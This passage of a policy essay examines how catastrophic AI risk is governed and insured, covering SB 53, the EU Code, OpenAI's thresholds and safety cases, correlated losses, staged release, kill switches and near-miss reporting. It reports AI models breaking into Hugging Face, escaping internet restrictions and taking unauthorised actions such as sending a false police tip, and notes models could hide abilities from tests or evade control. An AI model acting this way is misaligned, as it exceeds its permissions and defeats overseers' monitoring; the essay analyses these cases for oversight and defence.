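The Code is stricter about methods. It will often require developers to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. Hardly any method can do that for a rare catastrophe, so the Code in effect requires the best methods available.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to TensorFeed, a site that covers AI, the law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers have to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in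 a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control.

The law sets a numerical threshold for severity but describes probability only as "foreseeable and material". It has no equivalent of the falling line on an F/N chart, which lowers the acceptable frequency as the number of deaths rises, so the same definition covers a risk of 51 deaths and a risk of 51 million. A black swan in Taleb's sense falls outside the definition because the developer can't foresee it. The definition also excludes damage that builds up over many incidents, which is the danger Kasirzadeh calls accumulative.

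President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement, in September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee it all.

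The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". A company's controls could work perfectly and pass such an audit but still leave a 1% chance of disaster, because nobody has agreed on how much remaining risk is acceptable. Kumari also points out in *US AI accord* that the Accord doesn't specify a single testing method or a common auditor.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December 2026. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a first board committee review by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

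The government also has a separate framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. When officials were about to brief companies on it in August 2026, the White House would not comment on whether it would be made public, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Unless the framework is published, outsiders can't check decisions against any limits it sets.

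*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes that the government do more of the judging. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI, much as they already do for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and set the safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies while the companies made key decisions. This would bring more consistency, but the levels would still sort models by hazard and would not necessarily set a limit on acceptable risk.

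### OpenAI's thresholds in practice

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has two main thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently" minimize the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

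OpenAI also wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sorts capabilities into three tiers, to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code. At the top cyber tier, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI estimates the probability of harm for several kinds of risk, but the framework sets no maximum acceptable probability. As a precaution, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had.

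The tiers for loss of control are mostly exploratory, and the top one may be hard to apply. A model belongs there if monitoring can't reliably show whether it is evading human control, but such a model might also hide its abilities from the tests meant to place it in that tier.

In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. By then, another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. This is a basic weakness of capability thresholds if safeguards begin only when a developer recognises a capability, because a developer that underestimates a model will not apply the safeguards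 it needs.

After possibly reaching the highest threshold in its framework, OpenAI paused about two weeks of training, put its largest planned run on hold and started to rewrite the framework. It also made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which increases their computation by about 20%. The framework allows both the pause and the added safeguards.

OpenAI has since begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In aviation or nuclear power, a safety case can start from a numerical claim, such as a limit on the yearly chance of an accident, and support it with smaller claims about each part of the system. For an AI training run, the smaller claims might be that the model can't reach the internet, that a monitor would detect it if it did, and that staff could stop it in time.

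OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes full safety cases as a goal. The company believes developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run, but doubts that these can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft and reactors, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. That is a fair description of the problem, but it means that, for now, a safety case from OpenAI is weaker evidence than one from an older industry.

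By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet the company's standards. OpenAI's staff decide whether the evidence is good enough, and an advisory group and a board committee may review their decisions.

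People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes OpenAI's plan for industry-wide limits, which would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's own scores. Perplexity is an even less direct indicator of harm than the capabilities in OpenAI's present tiers, since how well a model predicts text doesn't show who will use it or for what.

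### Kolt's case for regulating tail events

The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) that proposals such as the EU AI Act mainly address immediate harms, like biased lending decisions, and neglect larger and longer-term ones, such as damage to critical infrastructure or democratic institutions.

Kolt argues that the market gives developers too little reason to invest in safeguards, because they earn the profits from an AI system but don't pay for harm spread across a whole society. Technical progress makes the problem harder, because new abilities can appear without warning and people increasingly use AI where mistakes can do serious harm. Kolt proposes "algorithmic preparedness", five principles for regulation that include anticipation, diversification and experimentation.

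Kolt uses "black swan" loosely, since many of the AI harms in the article are grey swans that people have already described. This helps Kolt's case, because lawmakers can make rules about a danger once someone has described it.

The EU Code and SB 53 both deal with catastrophes, so Kolt's complaint is less true than it was. It still applies to damage that builds up slowly. SB 53 covers only single incidents, and OpenAI's framework includes harmful manipulation of public opinion, but OpenAI has not yet set any tiers for it. Li and colleagues would object that present harms also get too little attention. Both complaints could be right, since a law can neglect people AI is already harming and also do little about disasters.

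### Objections to numerical limits

A developer that can't release a model until its estimated risk is low enough has a strong reason to produce a low estimate. If the estimate is the product of five uncertain inputs, an analyst who lowers each one by 40% cuts the result 13-fold, though no single change would look outrageous. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this incentive. They also point out that setting the limit in advance prevents a company from seeing the estimate first and then deciding that this much risk is acceptable.

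Developers can game capability thresholds too, for instance by using tests that don't bring out everything a model can do. In either case, it would help if someone without a stake in the release made the estimate and published the inputs.

People can also read a precise number as knowledge that nobody has. Carpenter and colleagues compare AI with medicine. A drug regulator who worries about liver damage knows what it looks like and can count the cases, but only because doctors spent more than a century developing common terms, diagnostic tools and reporting systems. For advanced AI, nobody can even list all the harms that deserve a probability. A figure like 2.7 × 10^−16 per use may be calculated correctly, but no one could honestly claim to have measured it. No calculation can show that a system meets a limit below the floor set by the chance that the analysis is flawed.

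This is a good argument against basing a release decision on a single number, which Koessler and colleagues don't propose, but a weaker one against using rough numbers to choose safeguards. A developer that doesn't know whether a risk is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000 can still identify which step in the chain contributes most to it.

The remaining worry is that people could use small probabilities to justify stopping any technology. Every useful technology has some chance of contributing to a disaster, and an opponent can ask for a limit too low for anyone to prove a system meets it, such as one that would take 30,000 years of use to confirm. Critics have accused even ALARP of being vague, encouraging harmful caution and stifling innovation. A limit on harm alone also doesn't account for what people lose by going without the technology.

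Under a rule without numbers, a company can claim that it has "sufficiently" minimized almost any risk, and an opponent can deny it just as easily. With a numerical limit, both sides at least have to say how much risk they would accept, and others can compare that with the risk society tolerates from nuclear reactors and aircraft. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit, but regulators would have to decide how to weigh the benefits of AI, which safeguards are worth their cost, and how to treat risk estimates that could be wrong by a factor of 100.

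## Insuring losses that could strike everyone at once

An AI company that stays within a risk limit can still cause a disaster that someone has to pay for. Insurance spreads such costs well unless all the customers have losses at once.

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $10 million loss. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is about $31 million, and claims exceed $190 million in fewer than one year in 200. If one shared cause triggers all the losses together, the average is still $100 million, but each year the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion.

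Correlation makes insurance much more expensive. To pay every claim in 199 years out of 200, the insurer needs premiums that cover the average claims, plus capital of about $90 million if losses are independent or $9.9 billion if they are correlated. If investors want an 8% annual return on that capital, each customer pays about $107,000 a year in the first case and $892,000 in the second for the same coverage. Selling more policies makes the insurer's results steadier when losses are independent, but when they are correlated, doubling the number of policies doubles the claims it would face at once.

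Partial correlation is easier to miss. If only a tenth of each customer's risk comes from the shared cause, the insurer faces the $10 billion bill once in 1,000 years on average. An insurer that prepares only for the worst year in 200 would hold about as little capital as if all the losses were independent, and the shared failure would bankrupt it.

Pooling can fail even when losses are independent, if their distribution has a fat tail. At a tail index of 0.74, which Henderson and colleagues found for the number of victims in cyber incidents, ten times as many policies would typically produce about 22 times the total loss. Insurers can cut off that tail by limiting what each policy pays, but this helps much less when every customer claims at once.

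### The case that AI losses are becoming harder to insure

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, argues that AI agents could produce correlated losses. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a defect in one model could lead to claims from thousands of businesses. Many developers keep a backup model from another company, which helps if the main model goes offline but not if it has already given thousands of customers the same bad advice.

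Insurers may not know how much of this risk they have already taken on. The study estimates that more than 90% of their exposure to AI agents is in "silent" coverage, older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers never set a price for that risk, and customers may not learn whether they are covered until a court decides.

The study's 37 authors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, the insurers QBE and Generali, and the broker Aon. Four, including the lead author, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and maintains a safety standard that its customers must meet. The company would profit if readers concluded that businesses need more AI insurance and better standards. This is a reason to check the evidence, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

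Only a short list of cases suggests that the worst incidents are getting larger. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, which cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars. By 2025 the list included a suit by Wolf River Electric, a solar company that says it lost contracts because of false claims in Google's AI search results. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, the company wants more than $110 million. In the same study, aicentral expects some wrongful death suits to settle for millions or tens of millions.

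The growing number of incidents probably explains part of the rise in record losses. The study estimates that incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew about 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per use fell by about 80%. With four times as many incidents and an unchanged tail index of 1.16, the largest loss would typically be about 3.3 times as large. The increase from Air Canada to Wolf River is far larger, but it compares an amount paid with an amount sought, in cases chosen for the study. The list therefore makes a worsening tail plausible but does not measure it.

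In the study's worst scenario, a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage costs the US economy several trillion dollars over five years, because insurers suddenly withdraw cover, businesses stop adopting AI and investors pull out. Insurers withdrew cover in a similar way after September 11, when they excluded terrorism from their policies. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans, which grounded planes and halted construction.

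But the study's own figures for September 11 put direct losses of life and property at about $56 billion and the total at about $150 billion, or 2.7 times as much. At that ratio, $100 billion in direct losses would lead to a total of about $270 billion, not several trillion. The larger figure relies on models of cyber catastrophes and on the economy's present dependence on AI investment. September 11 is weak evidence for that figure, but it could still be right, particularly since the government stepped in after 2001 and limited the damage.

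### The market in late 2026

Insurers are gaining the right to exclude AI-related claims. The main American publisher of standard policy wording introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026 and is considering more for AI agents. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that more than 60 insurers have filed for exclusions and that state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an accusation alone could leave a customer without cover.

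Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* counts 2,369 AI exclusions filed for general liability policies by mid-2026, but describes their use so far as limited. AIG, one of the largest insurers, has said it has no plans to apply its own.

The broker Marsh opposes broad AI exclusions, which its chief executive said could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh represents the buyers, who would rather keep cover they never paid extra for. But if an exclusion is explicit, buyers at least know they have a gap to fill.

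Companies can buy dedicated AI policies, but the limits are low. Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. In the same article, the head of Testudo, another AI insurer, says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) put OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at no more than $300 million.

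The main obstacle for insurers is that one error could lead to many claims at once. Aon's Kevin Kalinich, a co-author of the underwriting study, has said that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at a single company, but could not afford a model provider's mistake that led to 1,000 or 10,000 claims.

Anthropic acknowledged the gap when it filed to go public in October 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes its warning that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies list every risk they can think of in these filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not an estimate, but it is consistent with the low coverage limits insurers now offer. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic has about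 $131 billion on hand, more than 2,600 times the largest payout under Munich Re's policy. For a company that rich, such a policy mainly serves to show investors and regulators that an outsider has examined its models.

Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, has studied which AI risks can be insured. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarises the study. He considers some risks manageable, including operational errors with clear causes and limited losses, certain liability claims, and cyberattacks that use AI. Failures that hit many organisations at once are much harder to insure, as are losses where nobody can tell who is responsible and extreme scenarios with little history.

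Eling recommends narrow coverage, low limits and prices based on scenarios. This is sensible for an insurer that wants to survive, but it leaves customers to bear the tail losses. Cyberattacks aren't entirely manageable either, since one attack can hit many customers.

The Geneva Association, an international association of insurers, found that more than 90% of the businesses it surveyed wanted insurance against AI risks, and over two thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. That demand might support a market for insuring ordinary AI errors, but probably not shared catastrophes, since full correlation raised the price more than eightfold in the pooling example.

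### Nuclear layers, terrorism backstops, mutuals and bonds

Governments and industries have faced uninsurable tail risks before. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made commercial nuclear power insurable in the United States by dividing the cost of an accident into layers. Ordinary insurers now cover roughly the first $500 million. All reactor operators jointly cover about the next $13 billion, which they pay after an accident, whoever caused it. The federal government backs both layers.

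CSIS describes an AI version with the same first layer and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If the pool were $20 billion, a $100 billion disaster would leave the government with about $80 billion to pay. The pool might also be unreliable, because only a handful of AI companies would share it, compared with about a hundred reactors in the nuclear layer. Each company would have to find several billion dollars, probably just as the disaster was scaring off its investors.

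It would also be harder to decide when an AI scheme should pay. A reactor accident happens at a known site under one regulator, but a model's failure could appear as small losses at thousands of firms. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether a war exclusion applied to a $1.4 billion claim. A law creating an AI backstop would need to specify in advance what counts as an event, the minimum loss and which official certifies the event.

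Terrorism schemes are simpler. Britain created Pool Re in 1993, after IRA bombings in London drove reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers) out of the market. In 2002 the United States passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government shares losses above a threshold, so that insurers would cover terrorism again. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls the American scheme a straight subsidy and cites evidence that it has made policyholders less careful.

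In a mutual, the policyholders own the insurer, so each helps pay for the others' mistakes and has a reason to watch the others. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, charges lower premiums for good inspection results. Serious incidents have since become much rarer, though regulators also tightened their rules. AI developers could do the same, but they would have to let direct rivals inspect their most valuable secrets.

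The study also uses nuclear history to argue that insurers can price a new danger with little data. In the 1970s, insurers estimated the rate of serious incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, which the study says is much closer to the truth than the *Reactor Safety Study*'s one in 20,000. But the *Reactor Safety Study*'s figure was for core melts. At one in 400, American reactors should have had about 12 serious incidents by now, and they have had one core melt, at Three Mile Island. Either the insurers were also counting lesser accidents, or their estimate was too high.

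Catastrophe bonds bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors put, say, $1 billion into a trust and collect high interest. If a specified disaster happens, the trust pays the money to the insurer and the investors lose it. Because the money is already in the trust, the investors can't default. The interest rate on a bond covering AI risk would also show how large investors think the risk is. But investors know much less about a frontier model than its developer does, and they would demand higher interest to make up for it. In the cyber insurance market, catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover.

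### Does a backstop make developers careless?

People who don't bear the full cost of a disaster have less reason to prevent it, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance per year of causing a $100 billion disaster, and a safeguard costing $300 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard saves $500 million a year in expected losses, so it is worth buying. But if the developer pays only the first $20 billion and the government pays the rest, the safeguard saves the developer just $100 million a year, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it.

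Abolishing the backstop might not fix this. A company can't lose more than it owns, so a developer worth $30 billion would save only $150 million and still refuse. Governments also tend to rescue the public after a disaster, whether or not they promised to. The fair comparison is therefore between an explicit backstop and an unspoken one, for which the government collects no premium and sets no conditions.

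Charging for the backstop can restore the incentive. If the government charges the backstop's expected cost, the premium is $800 million a year without the safeguard and $400 million with it. Including the $100 million saved on its own layer, the developer saves $500 million a year by adding the safeguard, so it buys it. But this works only if the government can tell that the risk has halved, and estimates of such rare events are seldom that good. If the premium is the same with or without the safeguard, the developer has no more reason for care than before. A backstop should therefore start only after companies have lost a great deal, and it should require specific safeguards instead of relying on price alone.

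Private insurers can't be relied on to make their customers take care. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and how much they covered, made only superficial security demands, and reimbursed ransoms that arguably financed further attacks. CSIS still wants Congress to prepare a backstop, alongside licensed organisations that would verify AI systems. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of those organisations, sponsored the research.

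The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears about whether AI risks can be insured are exaggerated, since existing policies already pay some AI claims and a separate market should develop as it did for cyber risk. They may well be right about ordinary claims, but paying those claims doesn't show that the market could survive a single failure that affects thousands of customers.

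### What no policy can cover

After human extinction, no one would be left to pay or receive compensation, but even a much smaller disaster could be too large for any scheme to cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion in the United States alone. The two private layers of the nuclear scheme would cover about 0.1% of a loss that size, and a government would have to raise the rest from an economy the disaster had just damaged.

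Liability insurance also needs someone who can sue and a company to blame, so it does little about a gradual loss of trust in the news or a concentration of political power, however harmful these become.

Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar and co-author of the underwriting study, wants companies to pay for uninsurable disasters before they happen. He proposes that courts award larger punitive damages after near-misses. If a failure had a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a $10 trillion disaster, the damages would be $10 billion. But a court would have to estimate that chance, and a tenfold error would change the damages tenfold. Other scholars would limit or bar punitive damages because such damages make liability harder to insure.

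## Limiting the damage from failures nobody foresaw

Some measures limit damage whatever the cause. A firebreak, for example, can stop a fire whether lightning or a cigarette started it. Such measures can help even in a black swan, an event that everyone's model left out, when nobody has written a scenario, estimated a probability or built a specific safeguard. Insurance, by contrast, pays only after a disaster, and only if the policy covers it.

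### Layers of defence

Engineers protect dangerous systems with several safeguards, so that one can fail without causing a disaster. But a common cause can disable them all, as with the reactor pumps. If three safeguards each fail in one case out of 100, and the failures are independent, all three will fail together in one case out of a million. If there is also a one in 1,000 chance of a common cause, such as a mistake that all three designers made, joint failure becomes about a thousand times more likely.

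Adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind won't help, because the common cause would defeat it too and the joint failure rate would stay at about one in 1,000. A fourth safeguard that the common cause doesn't affect would cut the rate to about one in 100,000, even if it fails in one case out of 100 like the others. A mediocre safeguard that works differently can therefore be worth more than an excellent one of a familiar kind. People can check what the existing safeguards have in common without predicting the next failure.

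OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists three safeguards for the company's most capable models: training them to behave as intended, monitoring them, and restricting what they can reach. During training, when OpenAI is less certain how a model will behave, it relies more on restrictions and monitoring. Once people use the model widely, its own behaviour matters more.

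### Programs that failed together

One way to seek independence is to have separate teams write the same program, then run all the versions and use the majority answer. If each of three versions fails independently on one input in 1,000, a majority fails on about three inputs in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide whether radar echoes came from a threatening missile. They all worked from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment, and then ran on a million more.

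Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But 1,255 tests caused two or more programs to fail together, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. In two of those tests, eight programs failed.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. For example, more than one program used the angle between three points to check whether they lay on a straight line, but handled only one of the two angles that a straight line can produce. One of these programs failed 231 times because of this, and another failed 37 times, always when the first failed too. About half of all the faults appeared in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, or that testing catches unusual mistakes more easily than common ones.

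The programs were short, and the result might not hold for other problems. But in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and got a similar result. Five agent systems wrote the 48 programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected. Many had calculated the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them.

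Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently, the average for a group of three would have been about 0.3. Voting removed most of the mistakes that only one program made, including those of one program that had failed 10,469 times, but it couldn't remove the mistakes that most of a group shared.

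Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't easily establish independence when failures are very rare. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, both should fail together once in 10 billion runs. By the rule of three, testers would need 30 billion runs without a joint failure to confirm that the rate is no higher. According to Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), small changes in how the teams work are also unlikely to reduce joint failures much.

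Language models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even people answering independently would agree more than a third of the time. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even across companies, which is more worrying. Better models may therefore fail less often, but a larger share of their failures may happen together.

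OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the defending models share the other models' blind spots, adding more of them to a layered defence will help less than it seems.

### Staged release

A developer can limit the harm from an unknown failure by releasing a new model to a small group first. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in 100,000 uses, and the developer needs two days to notice a failure and withdraw the model. If people use the model 100 million times a day from the start, it will fail about 2,000 times in those two days. If a small group uses it 10,000 times a day, the first failure will come after about ten days on average, and the developer will probably withdraw the model before a second.

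The table shows the chance that a failure appears during each of three 30-day stages.

| Uses per day | Uses in 30 days | Failure rate of 1 in 100,000 | Failure rate of 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300,000 | 95% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 3 million | almost 100% | 26% |
| 1 million | 30 million | almost 100% | 95% |

The price is a three-month delay for everyone else, including people whom the model would have helped.

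OpenAI and Anthropic both release some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of one model revealed unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed, so it paused access and improved the safeguards before restoring it. This is OpenAI's account of its own success, but it's a real case of staged release exposing a problem that nobody had thought to test for.

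Staged release is much less useful if the early users are unlike the later ones. Trusted partners rarely include criminals, for example. A small trial can also miss some failures that depend on scale. If each error among AI agents causes further errors in proportion to the number of agents, a system that would average one further error per error at full scale would average only 0.1 in a trial at a tenth of that scale. Cascades in the trial would die out almost at once, giving little warning of the larger ones possible at full scale.

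A small release also doesn't help if the first failure is irreversible and enormous, because one user is enough to cause it. Releasing in stages fails too if the harm takes longer to appear than the stages last. A model might write code with a hidden flaw that attackers discover a year later, or behave well until it has more power. Every stage in the 90-day example above would then pass without a warning.

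### Halting and rolling back

Noticing a failure limits the damage only if someone can stop it. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the company's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The monitoring did detect the breach. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the automatic stop didn't work, and staff shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours later. Part of the problem was confusion about whether anyone should stop the run.

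OpenAI then paused its most capable models' training, evaluation and tool use for 11 days. It has since introduced a central system that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that output also stops if the central system goes down. Railway engineers design brakes on the same principle. The brakes come on if pressure is lost, so an unforeseen fault is more likely to stop the train than to leave it running.

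The 35 seconds are a small part of the total delay. In August, OpenAI said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. Staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. If a harm doubled every ten minutes, it would grow 64-fold in an hour and about 33,000-fold in two and a half hours. Deciding faster would help much more than reducing the 35 seconds to zero.

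Halting is costly, so people hesitate. Suppose a halt costs $50 million and would prevent a $10 billion disaster if the alarm is real. Halting is worthwhile if more than one alarm in 200 is real, which means accepting up to 199 false alarms for each real one. Few managers would keep their jobs through that many false alarms, so it makes sense to agree on when to halt before the first alarm.

Shutting down a system also gets harder as more people depend on it. A ThoughtSpot executive argues in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* that large organisations run thousands of connected models and agents, so shutting them all down to stop one could do more damage than the original problem. The point is sound, although ThoughtSpot sells data software to such organisations. A hospital will act sooner if it can cut off one agent's access to one database than if its only option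 is to turn everything off.

Rolling back to an earlier version can restore a faulty service, but only if the developer has kept that version ready to run. A rollback can't recover stolen records or recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### Reporting near misses

American pilots can report near misses in confidence to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, and they can usually avoid a penalty for an honest mistake. These reports can reveal a danger before it kills anyone. Suppose a flaw causes an accident one time in 100 and a near miss the other 99 times. Even if people report only one near miss in ten, the chance that a report will arrive before the first accident is 91%.

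TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts about 30 cases, disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October 2026, in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. About half affected an outside party. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. The article's author co-founded a security company, which stands to gain from such worries, but delays that long leave other organisations exposed to the same failure.

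Disclosure can prompt other companies to check their own records, as it did with Anthropic's hacking exercises. But companies have reasons to keep quiet, since a report can lead to lawsuits or reveal a weakness to attackers. Laws can require reports of serious harm, but a near miss often has no victim to complain, so a reporting scheme needs to protect the people who come forward.

A rise in reports doesn't necessarily mean that AI is getting more dangerous, and the same is true of press coverage of self-driving cars. Reports can also arrive late. Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days for self-driving incidents. Near-miss reports are therefore better for finding new kinds of failure than for measuring how common failures are.

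### Reserves and recovery plans

Organisations that AI could damage can also prepare to recover. According to AI Safety Book, people can develop in advance the ability to respond to a tail event, but not the details of the response. A hospital can keep offline copies of its records and practise working on paper even if it doesn't know whether the next outage will come from criminals, a bad update or an AI agent that deletes the wrong files.

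Spare capacity is hard to fund when nobody can name the event it would protect against. Suppose an outage costs a hospital $2 million a day, and offline backups would cut the recovery from 20 days to two, saving $36 million per outage. If the hospital counts only unforeseen AI failures and guesses that one happens every 1,000 years, the backups are worth $36,000 a year. If it counts serious outages from any cause, and one happens every 20 years, the backups are worth $1.8 million a year. The best way to fund protection against black swans may therefore be to buy safeguards that also help with ordinary outages.

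Reserves that are big enough for isolated failures may be too small when many sites fail at once. Ten hospitals can share a mobile generator if they lose power one at a time, but if an attack cuts the power to all ten, only one can use it.

### Variety among providers

If every business uses the same AI provider, one serious flaw affects them all. Suppose each provider has a 1% chance per year of such a flaw. With five equal-sized providers whose flaws are independent, the chance of at least one flaw rises to about 4.9%, but each flaw affects only a fifth of businesses, so the expected number affected stays the same. Using several providers reduces the expected damage only if damage grows faster than the number of businesses affected, as it might when businesses can no longer help one another. If damage grows with the square of that number, having five providers instead of one cuts the expected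 damage by about 80%.

Real providers are less independent than that. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often missed the right answer. Weak models probably also lowered the vote's accuracy.

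Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random. Part of this overlap in rejections is reasonable, because every firm was hiring for the same job and some applicants suited it poorly. Still, when one firm's model misjudges an applicant, the next firm's model may make the same mistake.

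Having a variety of AI providers can increase the danger when a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one provider with weak safeguards, and each additional provider is another chance to find one. Several different providers are still safer than one for power grids and hospitals, where the worst case is everything failing at once. But a planner trying to prevent weapons misuse should care more about the weakest provider's safeguards than about variety.
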